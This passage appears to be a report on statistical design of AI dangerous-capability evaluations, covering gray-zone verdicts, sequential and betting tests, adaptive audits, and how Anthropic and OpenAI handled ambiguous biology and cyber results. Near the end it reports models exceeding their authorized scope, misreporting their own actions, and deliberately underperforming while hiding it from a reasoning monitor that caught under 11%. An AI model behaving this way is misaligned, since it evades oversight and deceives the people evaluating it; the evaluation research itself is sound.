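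Scores still need this correction when the scorer agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected scores produced too many false positives, and for many measures of agreement the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". Agreement is especially uninformative for rare harms. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a scorer that never flagged anything would agree with people 99.9% of the time. At the same rate, a random sample of 300 labeled responses would include no harmful ones 74% of the time.

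### A gray zone that allows for bias

The gray zones in Shan's design and in the interval rule allow only for random error. In the earlier benchmark of hacking tasks, a 60% success rate is acceptable and 70% is dangerous. With 67 independent attempts and Shan's limits, the gray zone runs from about 64% to 66%. If weak elicitation lowers every score by 10 points, a dangerous model will score like an acceptable one. The evaluation will clear it about 75% of the time instead of the planned 15%, and only about 10% of its evaluations will end in the gray zone. Ten times as many attempts with the same thresholds would raise the false clearance rate to about 98%.

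A planner can widen the gray zone by the amount the score might plausibly understate the true rate. If that amount is 5 points, a dangerous model might score only 65%, so the lower threshold has to separate 60% from 65%. The table shows how many attempts this takes if the evaluation should clear at most 15% of dangerous models and 75% of acceptable models that score 60%.

| Largest plausible understatement | Independent attempts needed to clear a model |
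|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| 5 points | about 270 |
| 8 points | about 1,700 |
| 10 points | Impossible |

If the test could understate a model's capability by 10 points, a score of 60% could come from either kind of model, and more attempts won't help until the planner reduces the bias. A positive control can show how much of a known capability the tests miss, and higher computation limits may recover some of it. If the planner cannot put an upper limit on the bias, no score is low enough to clear the model, and every result below the upper threshold belongs in the gray zone.

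## Collecting more data after an undecided result

If a gray verdict is due to random error, more data can often resolve it. Shan compares a three-outcome trial to an interim analysis, in which researchers check the results partway through a trial, stop if the result is beyond a boundary, and otherwise continue. Planners do not usually limit the chance of continuing, because another analysis will follow. A three-outcome trial ends even if the result is unclear, so Shan limits the gray zone in advance. A team running an automated evaluation can often add more runs the same day, so a gray verdict may be only temporary.

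Even one planned extension helps. Suppose an evaluation has Shan's limits, with 75% correct verdicts, 15% wrong ones and 10% gray ones under either hypothesis. After a gray verdict, the team doubles the sample and applies a single threshold midway between the hypotheses. That second decision is wrong about 19% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and the overall error rate is about 17%. The average sample is 10% larger than the original. A two-outcome test with the same error rate would always need 24% more data than the original sample.

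### Testing again at the same level

If a team keeps adding data and repeating the same test until it gets a firm verdict, each repetition is another chance for a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the overall false positive rate for repeated two-sided tests at the 5% level, with equal amounts of data added between tests.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
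|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

If testing can continue without limit, a false positive is certain. This problem affects Bhardwaj's rule, which passes or fails an AI agent once its 95% confidence interval no longer contains the bar. If a team checks the interval after each of five equal batches, an agent just below the bar will pass about 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% with a single check.

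Pocock's remedy is to make every test stricter. Keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5% requires a significance level of 2.94% for each of two tests, or 1.58% for each of five. Pocock applied the 1.58% level to data from a lymphoma trial, as if its investigators had planned five analyses. At the last one, 34% of patients had responded to one drug combination and 53% to the other, with a p-value of about 0.04. That would be significant in a single test but not in the last of five, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

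The stricter tests also need more data. A trial with 80% power and five analyses at Pocock's significance levels has a maximum sample about 23% larger than a trial with one analysis.

### Spending the error rate gradually

Pocock's method requires the team to fix the number of tests in advance. DeMets and Lan (1994) describe a more flexible method, called error spending, in *Interim Analysis*. The team chooses a function that sets how much of the total error rate it may use by the time it has collected a given fraction of the planned data. With a total of 5%, the team may use 0.6% by the halfway point under one common function and 3.1% under another. The first function leaves most of the error rate for the final test, which is therefore almost as powerful as a single test would be.

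With an alpha spending function, the team can change the number and timing of its looks at the data during the study. DeMets and Lan report that, with the usual functions, adding looks because the results seem promising has little effect on the error rate. But the team still has to fix the function and the planned total.

Shan's second example adds one look to the 64-event cancer trial, so that it can stop early if the drug seems useless. The total limit on wrongly rejecting a good drug is 15%. Shan spends 5% at the look, halfway through the trial, and leaves 10% for the end. With 33 events, the standard error of the log hazard ratio is 2/√33 = 0.348, and the early boundary is

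−0.431 + 1.645 × 0.348 = 0.142

This is a hazard ratio of 1.15, so the trial stops early only if patients taking the drug do noticeably worse than the others. A computer then finds the final thresholds that use the remaining error rates, and the smallest trial that reaches a correct firm verdict 75% of the time. That trial has 66 events and a final gray zone from 0.778 to 0.854.

The early look therefore adds only two events to the maximum. Trials of a useless drug cross the early boundary 34% of the time, so they average about 55 events.

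In a rule-in evaluation, an early boundary like Shan's would clear some models early and use up part of the allowed risk of false clearance. A safety team may prefer an early boundary on the other side, so that the evaluation stops early only when a model looks clearly dangerous.

### Changing the planned size

If the sample ends up larger or smaller than planned, the thresholds have to change too. Guo and colleagues describe a trial that tests whether a drug's response rate is above 40%. It treats 22 patients and then, if the results are not too poor, another 28. The verdict is "go" if at least 25 of the 50 respond, which happens just under 10% of the time if the true rate is 40%. If the second stage treats 31 patients instead of 28, the threshold rises to 27 of 53. Keeping it at 25 would raise the chance of a wrong "go" to about 18%.

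These new thresholds control the error rate averaged over all possible results from the first 22 patients. They are suitable if the sample size changed for a reason unrelated to the results, such as slow recruitment. If the team enlarged the sample because the early results were borderline, it needs a stricter condition. Given the results so far, the new plan's chance of a false positive must be no greater than the old plan's.

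Under that condition, a team cannot extend an ordinary test after its planned end. If the final result did not reject the null hypothesis, the old plan has no remaining chance of rejecting it, so the new plan cannot have one either. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes this as an exhausted error budget. A team that may want to extend its test has to either reserve part of its error rate beforehand or use a test with no fixed end.

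### Testing by betting

An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate even if the team looks at the results before deciding whether to stop collecting data. Such a test can be understood as a series of bets against the null hypothesis.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model answers 85% of questions correctly. An auditor starts with $1 and bets that the true figure is 55%. Each correct answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.45/0.15 = 3. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is

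0.85 × (0.55/0.85) + 0.15 × 3 = 1

so the auditor cannot expect to make a profit, whatever the stopping rule. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches $20, for example after three wrong answers in a row. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) applies the same idea to trials like Shan's, where every new event is a bet and the trial needs no maximum number of events.

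A team can test two hypotheses by making a bet on each. In the benchmark of hacking tasks, a 60% success rate is acceptable and 70% is dangerous. The first bet wins money if the results look more like 70%, and the second wins if they look more like 60%. The team flags the model if the first bet reaches $20 and clears it if the second does. Until then, the verdict is gray. A single test with 5% error rates would need 243 independent attempts. The figures for the betting version are approximate.

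| True success rate | Average attempts | Still gray after 243 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 125 | 9% |
| 65% | 215 | 32% |
| 70% | 130 | 11% |

Betting roughly halves the average sample size for clearly acceptable or clearly dangerous models, but some evaluations take much longer than a single test would. At a true rate of 65%, about 7% of evaluations are still undecided after 500 attempts. A borderline model that gets a firm verdict is about equally likely to be judged acceptable or dangerous, as in Shan's design.

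### An audit with two opposed hypotheses

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use betting for audits in which the auditor also chooses each test case in light of earlier results. Such an audit cannot measure a model's average performance, because the auditor deliberately looks for weak spots. It instead tests two null hypotheses:

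- **The model's null** is that no failure mode exists. A failure mode is a sufficiently common group of inputs on which the model performs below a set threshold. Rejecting this hypothesis means the auditor has found evidence of a failure mode.
- **The auditor's null** is that the auditor's search strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m observations. Rejecting this hypothesis means the model has passed this particular audit.

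If the auditor rejects neither, the audit is inconclusive.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's null before observation m, because the auditor might still find a failure mode. Only a failure can therefore come quickly. In their main experiments, m is 40. With a performance threshold of 85%, each correct answer can multiply the money by at most 1/0.85, so reaching the $20 needed for a pass takes at least 19 correct answers, starting with observation 40. The earliest possible pass is therefore at observation 58.

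The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated models with a weakness in chemistry. An auditor given the weakness in advance could detect it in 15 to 25 observations, but auditors that had to find it needed more. The best method learned which questions to ask, adjusted its bets to the observed failure rate, and spread them over possible starting points in case the search took time.

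Auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had the weakness. These passes were statistically correct, since the hypothesis concerns only each auditor's own strategy, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the model was robust. Zhou and colleagues show that the two hypotheses become exact opposites only if the auditor can eventually find any failure mode and the budget grows without limit.

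In the second experiment, the auditors tested a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Each audit stopped after at most 400 observations, and some were still inconclusive.

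### What flexibility costs

A betting test may need a much larger maximum sample than an ordinary test. Holmes and Walker (2026) say in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* that existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice the sample to match an ordinary test's power. In their example, an ordinary test had 90% power, but a betting test had only 44% with a maximum of 510 observations.

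Their alternative is to keep the ordinary test and predict its result. After each observation, the team calculates the probability that the ordinary test would reject the null hypothesis at the planned end if the null were true for all the remaining data. If that probability is high enough, the team stops and rejects the null. In the same example, this method had 91% power. Holmes and Walker find that it typically adds about 2% to the maximum sample size and reduces the sample size by 20% to 25% on average when the null hypothesis is false.

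*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) goes further and shows that any fixed-size test has an anytime-valid version that gives the same result at the planned end. But both methods start from a planned maximum, so they are most useful for stopping early. Betting is more useful when the team doesn't know how much data it will collect.

How much a team saves also depends on how close the result is. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of leading vision-language models, checking the results after each batch. When two models differed by more than 2 points, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the benchmark. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, the comparison typically used the whole benchmark. About 24% of all pairs were still indistinguishable after the full benchmark. A gray verdict often means the model is one of these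 close cases, so the average savings are a poor basis for planning an extension.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a UK AI Security Institute tool that stops collecting data once an estimate is precise enough, whether or not the estimate has crossed a threshold. In nine tests, the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs and barely changed the scores. However, it guarantees the width of its intervals but not their accuracy. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A narrow interval can also still contain the danger threshold, which leaves the result undecided.

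### When to extend an evaluation

A team should plan the extension before it sees any results, including the maximum sample and the rule for stopping. The extension also has to be large enough to matter. After a gray verdict under Shan's limits, the chance of a wrong final decision depends on how much data the team adds:

| Extra data, relative to the original sample | Chance of a wrong final decision |
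|---|---|
| None, with a coin toss | 50% |
| Half as much | 26% |
| The same amount | 19% |
| Twice as much | 11% |

These figures assume independent data and no bias. If the test may be badly biased, the team should improve it instead of extending it.

The team then has to choose between running the existing tasks more times and adding new tasks. In the earlier hacking benchmark, 32 tasks with five runs each were equivalent to about 69 independent attempts. Ten runs per task would raise this only to 80, and unlimited runs to 96. Doubling the number of tasks, with five runs each, would raise it to 137. Extra runs are therefore enough only if the target is below 96 independent attempts, and doubling the effective sample requires new tasks.

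Since items are slow to write, the team should prepare a reserve before the evaluation starts and assign items to the main set or the reserve at random. If experts write new items after seeing an undecided result, those items may be easier or harder than the originals. The tests described here treat observations as independent, so a team with several runs per item should analyze each item as a unit instead of counting every run as a separate observation.

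Finally, the extension has to finish early enough for the developer to act on the result. Suppose the release decision is three weeks away, and the developer would need two weeks to add and test safeguards if the model proved dangerous. That leaves one week for the extension, including scoring. A week may be enough for automated runs that take less than a day each, but not for another eight-week uplift trial like Active Site's. If the extension can't finish in time, the team has to make the release decision with a gray verdict, and the extra data can only inform a later decision.

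## Deciding and reporting when the verdict stays in the gray zone

A developer that runs out of time for testing must still choose whether to release the model, hold it back or release it with extra protections. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose extra protections when they could not tell whether a model had reached a biological threshold. Anthropic later rewrote its policy, partly because its evaluations had not resolved such cases.

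### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, written in September 2023, committed the company to introducing a stricter set of safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold. When it announced the third version in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to one, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

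Its example is biology, where Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests the company can run quickly. Anthropic can therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the test results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, and the results were still ambiguous. It also says that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic does not name the trial, but the description fits Active Site's, which could not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate.

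Larger samples would have solved only part of this problem, because only the laboratory trial would have benefited from them. A quick test can clear a weak model, since a model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through it. But if acceptable and dangerous models both do well on the test, asking ten times as many questions of the same kind would not separate them.

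Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. They include classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and responses. The company says the cost was reasonable. The new policy relies less on preset thresholds. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company will publish safety goals and grade its own progress, but it doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments. Every three to six months, it will also publish a Risk Report on the overall danger from its models. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances.

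### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High capability in biology and chemistry. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. OpenAI had given the same explanation, in the same words, for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent.

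The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared the scores with "indicative thresholds" based on how well experts did.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 31% | 55.5% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 84.1% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.0% |

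Three of the four scores are above the threshold, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests are saturated (too easy to separate strong models). It concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the models as High, but said laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used almost the same words and said the company was considering retiring the two tests. GPT-6.2, released in November, is also rated High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

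Some of these scores are less clearly separated from their thresholds than they look. If repeated runs add little information, the 95% interval around 84.1% on the tacit-knowledge test runs from about 73% to 91%, which includes the threshold. The 156 questions in the last test come from only 52 protocols. If the questions are all independent, the interval around 48.0% runs from 40% to 56%, entirely above the threshold. If a model tends to get all three questions about a protocol right or all three wrong, the effective sample size is 52, and the interval of 35% to 61% includes the threshold. This threshold is also uncertain, because it is the 80th percentile of 12 experts.

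Refusals can create much larger uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra declined to answer many of the tacit-knowledge questions. It scored 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes, with the 80% threshold in between. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound. A longer test would leave the same gap, but testing a version of the model without refusal training could close it. OpenAI has given such versions to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

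OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion about its highest threshold, Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short on all three tests of biological design, and OpenAI decided that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. In one test, the model predicted how well 1,000 variants of a viral shell would package. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.529 with the measured values, below the test's threshold of 0.600. With 1,000 independent variants, the margin of error is only about 0.05, so sample size was not the main problem. The conclusion depends more on whether 0.600, which OpenAI calls preliminary, is the right threshold and whether the tests brought out everything the model could do.

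Low scores can reasonably support a firmer conclusion than high scores. If a test covers a step that an attacker cannot avoid, a model that fails it is unlikely to help with the whole attack, while a model that passes may still fail at another step. This reasoning holds only if the step is a real bottleneck, which OpenAI describes as a hypothesis.

### What precaution costs

Applying safeguards after every gray verdict keeps false clearances down but raises false alarms, which is worthwhile if the safeguards impose little burden. With Shan's limits, acceptable and dangerous models each get a gray verdict 10% of the time, so the verdict does not change the odds that a model is dangerous. A developer may still be right to act because it considers a false clearance much worse than a needless precaution, but a competitor or government that weighs those errors differently has no new reason to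 follow.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help it persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards too. Instead, it found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

Precautionary ratings can also become routine. OpenAI has rated GPT-5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 High in biology. If it would give the next model the same rating whatever the four tests showed, the tests no longer affect the rating. That may be sensible, since the safeguards already exist and OpenAI could put the effort spent on those tests into testing the safeguards or into the Critical threshold. But outsiders learn nothing about a particular model from a rating that every new model receives. Safeguards also inconvenience harmless users, as OpenAI acknowledges about its cybersecurity protections.

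In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It was already pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it had begun monitoring every use of the model as an agent for risky actions. These precautions were temporary, and the firm verdict came 25 days later. Biology evaluations seldom move this quickly, because the most relevant evidence comes from laboratory trials.

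### Whether the thresholds softened

Critics object that Anthropic loosened its commitments just when they were starting to constrain it. A threshold is most useful when a company would rather ignore it. If the company can drop the threshold once it can no longer show that its models are below it, ambiguous results become a reason for less caution instead of more. Some critics would also rather a developer admit that it can't judge a capability than draw a confident conclusion from weak tests.

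Anthropic replies that the science of evaluation is not developed enough to provide "dispositive answers", so the tests could not support the decisions that depended on them. It also says that it could have made the safeguards for more capable models easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic is probably right that saturated benchmarks and an inconclusive laboratory trial are a poor basis for an if-then rule. But this does not explain the whole change, because a policy can keep a threshold and specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a model has passed it. Anthropic gives two further reasons, which would remain even if the evaluations were perfect: the political climate is opposed to regulation, and one company may be unable to provide the higher-level safeguards alone. On the safeguards, it cites a RAND report that describes the highest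 standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Ambiguity may have become harder to tolerate because of the burden the default action imposes. After a gray verdict, Anthropic could apply safeguards it already had. If the next level requires protections that nobody can build yet, the same precaution would mean withholding the model, possibly because of a false alarm. A company that adopts a precautionary default should therefore check in advance whether it can provide the required protections, and decide whether it would withhold the model if it can't.

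### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorized and one of how it reported its own actions.

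These questions are easier to answer than whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Evaluators can compare two models' behavior on the same automated tasks without recruiting novices. The predecessor also set a high standard. In one test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it never went beyond its authorized target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did 48% of the time without production safeguards. Because the baseline is near zero, even a few violations in a small test would show that the new model had gotten worse.

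A developer can make a firm decision on a borderline result. OpenAI said it shelved a model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*), which sounds like a narrow miss. The company could be strict because its next model was close to release. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, so even if the decision was a false alarm, it delayed an upgrade by only a few weeks.

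Skipping a borderline model and waiting for the next one works less well for dangerous capabilities than for bad behavior. A developer can train the next model to behave better, but that model will probably also be more capable in biology, so waiting for it is unlikely to turn a gray verdict into a clearance.

### What a developer can still learn

After an unclear phase II trial, a drug developer can run a larger trial or look at other endpoints, such as survival or side effects. The drug stays the same in the meantime, and few people outside trials take it. An AI developer that spends a year on a larger uplift trial may get a clear answer about a model that has already been replaced. A finding that the old model was dangerous could still be useful, because its more capable successors probably are too. If the trial finds that the old model was safe, its successors could still be dangerous.

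The developer therefore has to rely mostly on faster evidence. That evidence improves the later decision only if it lowers m, the probability that the decision is wrong. Lowering m matters more as gray verdicts become more common. If nearly every biological evaluation ends in the gray zone, the overall error rate is close to m.

**Staged release.** OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A stage like this can reveal faults that arise in ordinary work, even rare ones if there are enough sessions. But selected organizations are unlikely to include anyone making a weapon, so developers should expect no incidents whether or not the model could help make one. A staged release therefore leaves m about the same for a biological threshold.

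**Simulated use.** OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last response in past ChatGPT conversations, to predict how it would behave after release. The results suggested, for example, that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, simulated and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. Simulated use can lower m for decisions about how often a model misbehaves with ordinary users, but it does not measure what a determined attacker could achieve.

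Monitoring after release can limit the damage from a wrong decision, but only if the developer recognizes the misuse. The developer may see someone asking for help with a protocol but will not see what that person then does in a laboratory.

**Outside testing.** SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological capability, with no distinct jump. Its most consequential finding was that an early version of the model, tested with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. For a developer whose default action is to add safeguards, finding a weakness in them may be more useful than another estimate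 of capability.

Outside tests lower m less when they repeat the developer's own tests. OpenAI's virology questions come from SecureBio. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on them, close to the 53.5% that SecureBio found on its Virology Capabilities Test. This agreement suggests that neither team made a serious scoring mistake, but it adds little evidence about whether the model can help a novice in a laboratory. A short trial of the steps where novices usually fail, such as assembling DNA, would be more informative.

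Low scores on any follow-up test may also become less reassuring. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment only measured what the model could do when told to, but OpenAI still concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behavior reliably.

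### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts. Readers can grade a developer's report as fully, partly or not at all satisfying each of the standard's 28 criteria. Several criteria are especially useful when results are unclear. The report should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability and whether the evaluators chose them beforehand. It should also give the number of items and runs, the uncertainty in the score, and the evidence that would prove the conclusion wrong. Two further criteria cover how long the team had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreements about them.

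In one of the standard's examples, the evaluators register in advance that a score below 60% is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence for that ability and calls for further testing. No score on this test is enough to flag a model, so all scores in this higher range are in the gray zone. Stating this beforehand prevents a developer from later presenting a high score as a surprise that needs a new policy.

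STREAM assesses the report, not the evaluation, so a developer can satisfy it with a thorough account of a poor test. The checklist below adds the planned probability of a gray verdict, the effective sample size and the default action, which STREAM's criteria don't include. The entries describe an invented company that tests whether its new model can break into computer networks.

| What to report | Invented example |
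|---|---|
| **Before the first run** | |
| Hypotheses | An acceptable model succeeds in 40% of attempts at tasks like these, and a dangerous one in 55% |
| Both thresholds | Clear the model below 45% and flag it above 50% |
| Planned immediate error rates | 5% false clearance, 5% false alarm |
| Planned probability of a gray verdict | About 15% under either hypothesis |
| Unit and effective sample size | The unit is a task. There are 40 tasks with 5 runs each, and a pilot found a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, so the 200 runs are worth about 67 independent attempts |
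| Allowance for bias | None. If weak prompting hides 5 points of ability, the false clearance rate is 21% |
| Default action | Release with safeguards, run 40 reserve tasks within two weeks, then remove the safeguards only if the combined score is below 47.5% |
| **After the last run** | |
| Result and verdict | 47%, gray zone |
| Largest effect not excluded | A success rate of 59% (95% interval: 35% to 59%) |

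The effective sample size can affect the apparent verdict. If the company treated its 200 runs as independent, the interval would be 40% to 54%, which excludes the dangerous rate of 55%. A reader might then think the evaluation had cleared the model.

Readers can use the default action to calculate the overall error rates. After a gray verdict, the combined score from all 80 tasks would lead to the wrong decision about 10% of the time, which raises the false clearance rate from 5% to about 7%. These figures assume the test has no bias, and the row on bias shows how much they depend on that assumption.

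A developer may worry that publishing details of an evaluation would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to leave out sensitive material if they share it with an independent third party, which then confirms the relevant facts in the report. That way, the invented company could keep its hacking tasks secret and still publish every number in the table.
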